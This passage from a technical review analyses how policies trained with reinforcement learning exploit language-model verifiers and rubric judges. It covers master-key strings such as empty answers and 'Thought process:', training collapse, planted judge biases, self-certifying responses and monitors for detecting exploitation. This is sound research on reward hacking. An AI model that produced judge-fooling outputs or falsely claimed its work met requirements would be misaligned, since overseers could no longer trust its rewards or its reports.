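These figures are not directly comparable with the averages for single keys, because a judge that rarely accepts any one string can still accept at least one of the ten for most questions. They do show that replacing an older model with a newer one did not solve the problem. On GSM8K, each of these judges accepted an empty answer to more than 90% of problems.

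The only 2026 judge that Lyu and colleagues tested, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did better and accepted essentially one of their 14 strings. The half-billion-parameter xVerify was still the most resistant and accepted no string for more than 0.4% of the problems. Again, high accuracy on real answers did not guarantee resistance to these strings. R1-Distill-Verifier graded real answers more accurately than the model it was made from (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace for 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

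Newer reasoning models may also be better at following the reference. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, replacing the references never lowered GPT-5's accuracy by more than 2.8 points. On SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points, while the version that answers directly lost 49.3. If Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis is right, such models should be less likely to credit the policy with an answer they worked out themselves. But Lee and colleagues did not give them empty answers, and the master-key tests of newer judges cover only open models, so it is still unknown how often the commercial models of 2026 accept a blank space or "Thought process:".

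## What happens when a model is trained against a verifier it can fool

A verifier error that looks rare in a static test, where a researcher chooses the trivial answers, may become more common during training. The policy produces thousands of answers at each step, and training reinforces any that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### How one accepted answer spreads

Suppose a policy answers a hard question eight times and gets it wrong every time, and one of the answers is empty. A perfect verifier would reject them all, every advantage would be zero, and the question would drop out of training. But if the verifier accepts the empty answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The empty answer then has an advantage of +2.65, and the seven real attempts have −0.38 each. The update makes the empty answer much more likely and the real attempts less likely, including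 any that were nearly right.

A lone correct answer would have had the same advantage. The table shows how the advantages change if the group also contains correct answers, assuming the verifier accepts them and rejects the other wrong answers.

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of the empty answer | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
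| 0 | +2.65 | none in group | −0.38 |
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

On an easy question, GRPO reinforces the empty answer only slightly, and most of the update discourages the one answer that the verifier rejected. On a hard question, the empty answer is the only one the verifier accepts, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Across a whole training set, a trick increases reward roughly when the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's real attempts. A string that works on half of the questions would lower the reward of a policy that solves 80% of them and greatly raise the reward of one that solves 20%. This is only a rule of thumb, since GRPO compares answers within each question, but it shows why training on hard questions is risky.

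The update can reinforce the trick only after the policy has produced it, which is likely to happen at the scale of these experiments. If one answer in a thousand is empty, a batch of 8,192 answers, the size that Huang and colleagues used, contains about eight empty ones. Each one that the verifier accepts makes the next batch likely to contain more. Eventually most groups contain only empty answers. When the verifier accepts all eight answers in a group, every advantage is zero again, and the policy gets no signal that would lead it back to solving problems.

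### The run that led to master keys

The collapse that prompted Zhao and colleagues to look for master keys is an extreme case. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection gathered from the web, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, with four answers per question and normalized rewards, so the failure does not depend on GRPO's formula.

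During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and the policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply. The researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. Its whole response to 94.26% of them was "Thought Process:". Another 3.00% of responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were variations on that sentence. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

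This outcome is less surprising given the static tests, where the same phrase with a lower-case "p" had fooled this judge on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the set. The phrase was probably also easy for the policy to find, because it is a natural way to begin a solution and the policy only had to stop there.

The training included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this did not prevent the collapse. Such a judge does not always cause collapse, since Su and colleagues' policies had improved with rewards from the same model. Zhao and colleagues compare one run that collapsed with one that did not, so their experiment shows that collapse can happen but not how often.

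### A better verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues ran into trouble when they tried to improve a hybrid verifier that already worked. They replaced its small DeepSeek model with a fine-tuned version, R1-Distill-Verifier, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on DeepscaleR. On answers that the rules had failed to accept, fine-tuning had raised the model's average precision over four mathematical datasets from 68% to 73%, and its recall from 49% to 62%.

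At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions as a check on whether the rewards still reflected correct answers. For about 450 iterations, the training reward and GPT-4o's grades agreed closely. Then the training reward jumped. GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. At 8,192 answers per iteration, the hybrid verifier had graded about 3.7 million answers before the two measures diverged, so a much shorter trial would have missed the problem.

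Most of the exploits were single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long strings of gibberish. In one example, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy answered with a string of random characters. The verifier's written reasoning only copied out the string, yet the verifier judged the two answers equivalent. The rules in the hybrid offered no protection because the model rechecks every answer they reject.

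The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on the six mathematics benchmarks, barely above the 55.0% from training with rules alone and below the original hybrid's result. The harm was clearer on two other question sets. On Skywork-OR1, the training reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged at step 400, and the best checkpoint scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for training with rules. Because even the best checkpoint fell short, the verifier seems to have limited the policy's performance before the collapse as well.

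On the general science questions of WebInstruct-Verified, the divergence began after only about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, which was no better than before training, while the policy trained with rules scored 41.4%.

### Why the unmodified verifier survived

The original DeepSeek model had also accepted more than a fifth of single symbols and random strings in static tests. Yet the policy did not exploit the verifier, and the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit its weaknesses and warn that a stronger policy might.

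General ability cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of policy, trained on the same questions, exploited the fine-tuned version. The tricks available against the original may also have earned too little reward. Lyu and colleagues found that a lone opening brace fooled the fine-tuned version on 63% of DeepscaleR problems but the original on only 13%. For comparison, honest answers earned an average reward of between 0.43 and 0.56 in Huang and colleagues' run with xVerify on the same training set. At those rates, writing a brace would have earned more than solving problems under the fine-tuned verifier, but much less under the original.

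The gibberish exploit fits this explanation less well. In the static tests, the fine-tuned verifier accepted only 10.6% of random strings, about half as many as the original, yet the policy still fooled it with gibberish. Training reinforces the particular strings that work, so the policy doesn't need most random strings to be accepted. A verifier with a low average acceptance rate may still accept a few strings nearly every time.

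### Does accuracy predict resistance?

Huang and colleagues conclude that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not necessarily reflect its resistance to reward hacking. The table lists the four models they used in hybrids. Precision and recall are averages for answers that the rules had not accepted, and the next column gives the average acceptance rate for the 13 types of deceptive answer.

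| Model in the hybrid | Parameters | Precision | Recall | Deceptive answers accepted | Runs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, unmodified | 1.5 billion | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | 0 of 1 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 1.5 billion | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify | 3 billion | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | 0 of 1 |
| General-Verifier | 1.5 billion | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | 0 of 3 |

Only the comparison between the top two rows supports the conclusion, and it comes from a single question set. The two most accurate verifiers showed no sign of being exploited during training. R1-Distill-Verifier failed in all three of its runs, so its failure was not due to chance, but those runs test only one small model. The policy always had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers report no repeated runs with different random seeds.

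A single training run that doesn't collapse is weak evidence that a verifier is safe, because chance can decide the outcome. When Li and colleagues trained on MATH problems against a different judge with ten seeds, five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. One of the five produced coherent solutions for 150 steps but had collapsed by step 170.

The collapse reported by Zhao and colleagues extends the evidence to a much larger verifier, Qwen2.5-72B. It had done about as well as GPT-4o on ordinary accuracy tests, but the policy still learned to fool it almost completely. However, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from VerifyBench, one of those tests, that more accurate language-model verifiers tended to train better policies in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi mention a study in which the policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter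 verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. A verifier's accuracy evidently helps, but it does not guarantee that the policy will fail to fool it.

In Huang and colleagues' small sample, the share of deceptive answers a verifier accepts is a better guide than its accuracy to whether a policy will exploit it, since the exploited verifier accepted the largest share. But Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model, which scores individual steps of a solution, that a policy learned to exploit even though it had withstood deliberate attacks in testing. A verifier's weakness can also appear when the questions change. General-Verifier held up in all three of Huang and colleagues' runs, but training with it on the long expressions of the Principia Collection made Aggarwal and colleagues' policy worse.

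### What theory predicts when errors are random

Several theoretical studies ask how many verifier errors training can tolerate. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) give a simple condition for GRPO. Let TPR be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer (its recall) and FPR the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The difference, known as Youden's index, is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

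A perfect verifier has *J* = 1, and one that ignores the answer has *J* = 0. The rule-based verifier in the earlier example, with a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 3%, has *J* = 0.83.

The average reward is TPR for correct answers and FPR for wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from both, which leaves the difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is therefore *J*/σ. If *p* is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, Rad and colleagues show that it changes over time as

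$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, *p* falls toward zero. If it accepts both equally often, the policy drifts, and if it accepts wrong answers more often, the policy unlearns what it could do.

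The result depends on several assumptions. Rewards are 0 or 1, and updates are small and use enough samples to stay close to their average. The policy already answers the question correctly sometimes, because training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. Most importantly, the verifier's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, so it is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

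Under these assumptions, even a very poor verifier would eventually produce a perfect policy. One that accepts 50% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has *J* = 0.1, which is still positive. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training takes about twice as long when *J* = 0.5, but their equation gives a larger slowdown toward the end of training. With both error rates at 25% (*J* = 0.5), a policy that starts out wrong half the time needs about 2.4 times as many steps to get down to 10% wrong answers as it would with a perfect verifier, and almost five times as many to get down to 1%.

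Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python programs while randomly flipping some of the rewards. Accuracy on new problems improved when *J* was positive and declined when it was negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, the final score at *J* = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. False positives therefore did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*, and the noisy runs had not caught up when training ended.

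Other experiments have found that some models tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, even though that corresponds to *J* = 0.4 and should only have slowed its learning.

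### Errors that the policy can seek out

A master key breaks the assumption that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, 1% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of empty ones. Its overall false positive rate depends on what fraction of the policy's wrong answers are empty.

| Share of wrong answers that are empty | False positive rate | *J* |
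|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 48.0% | 0.42 |
| 100% | 95.0% | −0.05 |

A static test on ordinary answers would produce the figures in the top row, which suggest an excellent verifier. The verifier is the same in every row, and only the mix of answers changes. Training shifts the mix toward empty answers because they receive a higher average reward than any other kind, including correct ones. While *J* is still high, accuracy can improve even as empty answers make up a growing share of the wrong ones. Once *J* drops below zero, accuracy falls. This would look much like Huang and colleagues' run, in which training went well for hundreds of iterations and then suddenly collapsed.

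Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction at each moment. Their model also predicts that, when *J* is positive, the remaining wrong answers spread evenly across the different ways of being wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' run, almost all the wrong answers became the same two words.

A verifier's error rates can change even if the policy doesn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Stronger models presumably make mistakes that are harder to spot.

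Egashira and colleagues compared the effects of random and exploitable verifier errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, a task whose answers a program can always check, and planted errors in the verifier. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an error-free verifier. Moderate random errors delayed learning but made little difference to final accuracy.

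Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which confused the program that identified the language. Training pushes a policy away from answers that trigger false negatives, so these errors become rarer as long as the policy can express a correct answer another way. False positives become more common because training rewards the answers that trigger them.

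When the verifier accepted any response containing a certain word, the outcome depended on the word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier, leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the policy started mostly sound solutions with the word, and training then put little pressure on it to improve because the verifier accepted everything. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637.

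Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call the *conditional advantage* of a trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here *S*ₜ is the set of answers containing trigger *t*, and *A*\* is the advantage each answer would have if the verifier made no mistakes. A positive conditional advantage means that answers with the trigger are better than average. In tests with many three-token triggers, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start of training and tended to disappear if they were rare. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first.

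An empty answer is never correct, so its conditional advantage cannot be positive. These results suggest that empty answers should disappear during training if they start out rare. But Egashira and colleagues' policies learned their task quickly, so correct answers soon competed with any trick. On questions that a policy seldom solves, empty answers have less competition and may persist long enough to become common.

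Another of their tests gives the clearest evidence against judging a verifier by its initial error rate. Accuracy leveled off when the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. Accepting them on only one side halved the accepted range and lowered the initial false positive rate, yet the results were worse, and OLMo's performance collapsed. A one-sided error rewards a policy for consistently overestimating or underestimating, so training moves the policy away from the correct answer.

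The planted errors are a simplification, because real verifiers have several weaknesses at once, and these depend on the question as well as the answer. Gupta and Joshi suspect that static tests understate how often a policy will produce exploitable errors, but they know of no study that has measured this directly during training.

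## How training exploits rubric judges

A rubric judge gives partial credit, so a policy can gain reward from small grading errors without finding a master key. A fluent, relevant answer may receive credit for two or three criteria it does not meet, and GRPO will then favor it over an equally good answer that receives no undeserved credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric score can rise without the answers getting better. In a *verifier failure*, the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet. In a *rubric-design limitation*, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters, such as whether the rest of the response is true. A better judge should reduce verifier failures, but it would still not check for anything the rubric omits.

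### Checking each new credit

To study verifier failures, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, changing nothing else. GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge, since it agreed less often with the panel of three stronger models in the static test described earlier.

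The panel consists of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These models graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, but their grades did not affect the reward. The panel is therefore a *held-out judge*, a stronger grader that researchers use only to check whether the training reward reflects real improvement.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 test prompts. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

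$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, U_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

Here *w* is the weight of criterion *k* for prompt *i*, *N* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and *U* is 1 if the panel rejects it unanimously. The table gives a made-up example with five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
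| A | 5 | no | yes | 3 |
| B | 3 | no | yes | 0 |
| C | 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| D | 1 | no | yes | 0 |
| E | 4 | yes | yes | 0 |

The newly credited criteria are A to D, with a total weight of 10. The whole panel rejects B and D, which together weigh 4, so the exploitation rate is 40%. C does not count as exploited because one panel member accepts it, and E is excluded because the policy already had credit for it. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

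With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the new credit was for things that none of the three stronger models found in the responses. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies did not lower the rate. In medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, it again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

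These rates include the judge's chance errors as well as learned exploitation. An error-prone judge will newly credit some criteria by chance whenever the policy words its answer differently. As real improvement slows, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits, which would raise the rate even if the policy had not learned to exploit the judge. The rewards suggest that it did learn to do so. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes hiding a random part of each rubric at every step, also reports policies that learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses.

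The researchers also tested the two medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the grader. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its gain, but their scores work out to a loss of about 19%. It still ended well above its starting point. This decline is much milder than the collapses into empty answers described earlier, but it is harder to notice because the responses still look like medical advice and the training reward doesn't show it. All these results come from single runs.

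### Three ways to credit a criterion that is not met

Across the four main runs, the training judges newly credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then described in one sentence which requirement the training judge had failed to enforce. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these descriptions into three types of error.

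To meet one criterion in their medical rubrics, a response must state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The table uses invented responses to show how a judge could make each type of error on that criterion.

| Type of error | Share of cases | Response that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|
| Only part of a compound criterion is met | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass," with nothing about dilution |
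| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | "Hemoglobin concentration falls even though the body makes more red cells," which leaves the judge to infer the increase in plasma |
| The match is too loose | 29.4% | "Blood volume changes during pregnancy" |

The most common error within these types, at 32.9% of all cases, was to accept one of two required conditions and overlook the other. The judge's instructions were to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. The exception was criteria with examples introduced by words like "such as", where a response need not include every example, so some disputes over lists may be about how to read the instructions.

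GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. As training went on, the policy produced more of the responses that judges already tended to overrate, and it does not seem to have developed new ways to fool them. Mahmoud and colleagues take the stable mix as a sign that grading against a rubric has limits that don't come from any particular model. That may be right, but part of the stability could have other causes. One model described all the errors and another sorted them, which could have hidden differences between the judges. Most of the criteria are also about whether the response contains something, and a judge can get that wrong in only a limited number of ways.

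This analysis takes a lot of compute because every check needs the panel's three large models. *MetaRubric* (2026) proposes a test that does not need a stronger judge. The test takes a response, removes the evidence that a criterion requires, and checks whether the judge still gives credit for that criterion. The paper calls credit given without the evidence "vacuous credit".

### Biases and the return of approval-seeking

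Mahmoud and colleagues' taxonomy covers errors about whether a response contains something, but judges can also be influenced by how it is written. Earlier research has found that language models used as judges tend to prefer long answers, flattery and *self-certification*, in which an answer declares itself correct or complete. Learned reward models had similar weaknesses, because people also like long, confident and agreeable answers. Rubrics are appealing partly because they tie credit to specific content, so it matters whether training brings back answers written to please the judge.

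In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the biases themselves. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where *R*₍clean₎ is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the response has a chosen feature and to 0 if it does not, and α is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The researchers can then follow the clean score and the bonus separately. On a sample of responses, the clean score differed from human grades by 0.095 on average, so it is a reasonable measure of quality.

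The researchers planted preferences for particular words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed format, but not for length or flattery. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. The policy exploited the bonus for the planted feature in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to use a friendly tone on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because it rarely produced those features there to begin with.

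The other six runs took very different amounts of time to reach onset, which the table gives as the step at which the bonus was a noticeable part of the reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. The odds ratio is the odds of the feature appearing in good responses divided by the odds of it appearing in poor ones, over the first 60 steps. If 20% of good responses and 32% of poor ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53.

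| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases like "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Words like "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that often appeared in good responses spread early, because training reinforced them along with the good responses. Self-praise was more typical of poor responses and took more than 450 steps to spread. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, rare triggers that accompanied bad answers tended to disappear. Self-praise, by contrast, survived long enough to become dominant, so a run that shows no sign of exploitation after 400 steps may still show it later.

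Self-praise also did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training on VerInstruct, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two responses, the VerInstruct policy trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this evaluator favors some of the same features.

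A bonus of 0.5 is worth as much as meeting half of the rubric, and a real judge's bias toward a phrase is presumably weaker. The researchers also varied the size of the "feel free" bonus, α, on HealthBench. Exploitation began at step 133 when α was 0.3, at step 91 when it was 0.5, and at step 70 when it was 1.0. A weaker bias therefore seems to delay exploitation, but they did not test how weak it must be before exploitation does not occur at all.

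*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports self-certification that arose during training without being deliberately introduced. A policy trained first on example answers and then with rubric rewards increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had asked for. A search for such claims flagged 3,082 training responses, which had an average rubric score of 0.83. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so the rubric provided no learning signal for GRPO on those prompts.

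Training exploits rubric judges through a mechanism close to the one that makes models flatter their users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on a learned reward increases sycophancy, agreeing with the user at the expense of truth, when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. This condition does not require the reward to come from human preferences, so a rubric judge that overrates agreeable answers could presumably have the same effect.

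Among forms of approval-seeking, the evidence is currently better for self-certification than for flattery. Self-certification has appeared in an ordinary run as well as in planted ones. Wang and colleagues cite earlier reports of flattery from rubric training, but their own closest test is of a friendly tone, which is very different from telling users that they are right. Training has clearly again produced responses geared to please whoever assigns the score. With a rubric judge, these responses seem to assure the judge that the work is complete more than they compliment the user.

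### Warning signs during training

A developer who cannot afford a panel needs another way to tell when training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. For each of 300 test prompts, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses. Then they compute how probable the same policy finds each response with the rubric in view and with the rubric hidden:

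$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell_{\text{hidden}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell_{\text{shown}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *K* is the number of responses to each, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token of response *o*. If ℓ is −0.90 with the rubric hidden and −0.60 with it shown, the gap is −0.30, so a typical token is about 1.35 times as probable when the policy can see the rubric. As training teaches the policy to include what rubrics require, responses written with the rubric become more probable without it, and the gap moves toward zero. If training instead teaches the policy to exploit the judge, the gap should stop closing or widen again.

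In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both peaked partway through training, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. In the medical runs with this judge, the two peaked at the same checkpoint for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's reward for the policy with 32 billion. Stopping at the peak of the gap would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward.

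Two curves that both rise and then level off can easily be highly correlated, so the timing of the peaks is more useful evidence. Stopping early would also save little, because the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak. The gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot be used to detect an incomplete rubric.

In one check on this method, the original medical model could see the rubric, and the panel gave its responses an average reward of 0.75. Without the rubric, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38. The original model could already write much of what the rubrics required when it could see them, so training may have mostly taught the policy to guess those requirements.

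Wang and colleagues also tried detecting exploitation with an agent that reads the training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not how each total divides into clean score and bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and searches for the step at which the change began. Across the six runs with exploitation, its estimates of that step were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined samples from individual checkpoints missed exploitation in three of the six runs. Many of these shortcuts, such as ending with "feel free", look normal in a single response but are easy to spot when early and late text are compared, because they recur in thousands of responses. A policy that leaves out half of a compound criterion would not produce such a visible pattern.

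### When a better judge prefers a worse answer

The results so far assume that the rubric is correct. To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's responses to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy they had trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. The three panel models judged the responses with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

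The same models judged with and without the rubric, so a weak judge cannot explain the reversal. When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The table gives these ratings for the training-style prompts and HealthBench.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
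| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness rose, but every other measure fell on the training-style prompts. Using a stronger judge also reduced this problem, but did not solve it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points after training with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

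In the earlier test, the same policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 31.6%. That score also comes from rubrics, so the gain is not independent evidence of improvement. The HealthBench columns show that the panel slightly preferred the original model when it compared the responses without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues look for the cause in what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was for getting things right or leaving things out. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every false or irrelevant thing a bad one might add.

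Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for particular facts and one for making no errors. A short, accurate response with five of the facts scores 0.6. A response that adds twenty more claims, three of which meet further criteria and two of which are false, loses the point for accuracy but scores 0.8. GRPO will reinforce the longer response, even if the judge grades every criterion correctly.

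The trained policy behaved much like this. The share of inclusion-rewarding criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can meet those criteria by adding the same advice to see a doctor to every answer. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Training with a judge that had no bias toward length would also have produced longer answers, because the rubric itself rewards them.

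Longer responses also contained more false claims. For a given prompt, the number of false claims tended to rise as the response met more of the criteria for inclusion (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not (−0.01). So the policy may have made more errors simply because it made more claims. The panel rates factual correctness by the number of errors (5 for one or two, 3 for three or four), so a longer response with the same error rate gets a lower rating.

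This scale is defensible, since a patient who reads four false statements is worse off than one who reads two. But it means the judges without a rubric were not neutral. Their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Different instructions might have narrowed the gap. No people took part in the comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues also call their evidence on the cause correlational, because they did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics.

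Response length is a more likely reason for the smaller losses on HealthBench than its rubrics. Responses grew by a factor of 1.7 on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 on the training-style prompts. The paper suggests that the smaller losses fit HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and to leaving things out. But the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases and the judges saw no rubric, so this does not follow.

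*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in medical consultations. The researchers trained the policy on criteria about coverage and held back a set written by physicians. After training, responses were four times as long and did better on the coverage criteria but worse on the physicians' criteria. The same judge graded both sets, so the difference came from the criteria. Judge errors also increased in the same run. By the end, on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, up from about a quarter before training.

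### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

An incomplete rubric can fail to penalize a bad answer, but a rubric can also require one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a user asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The accompanying documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain that none can be derived.

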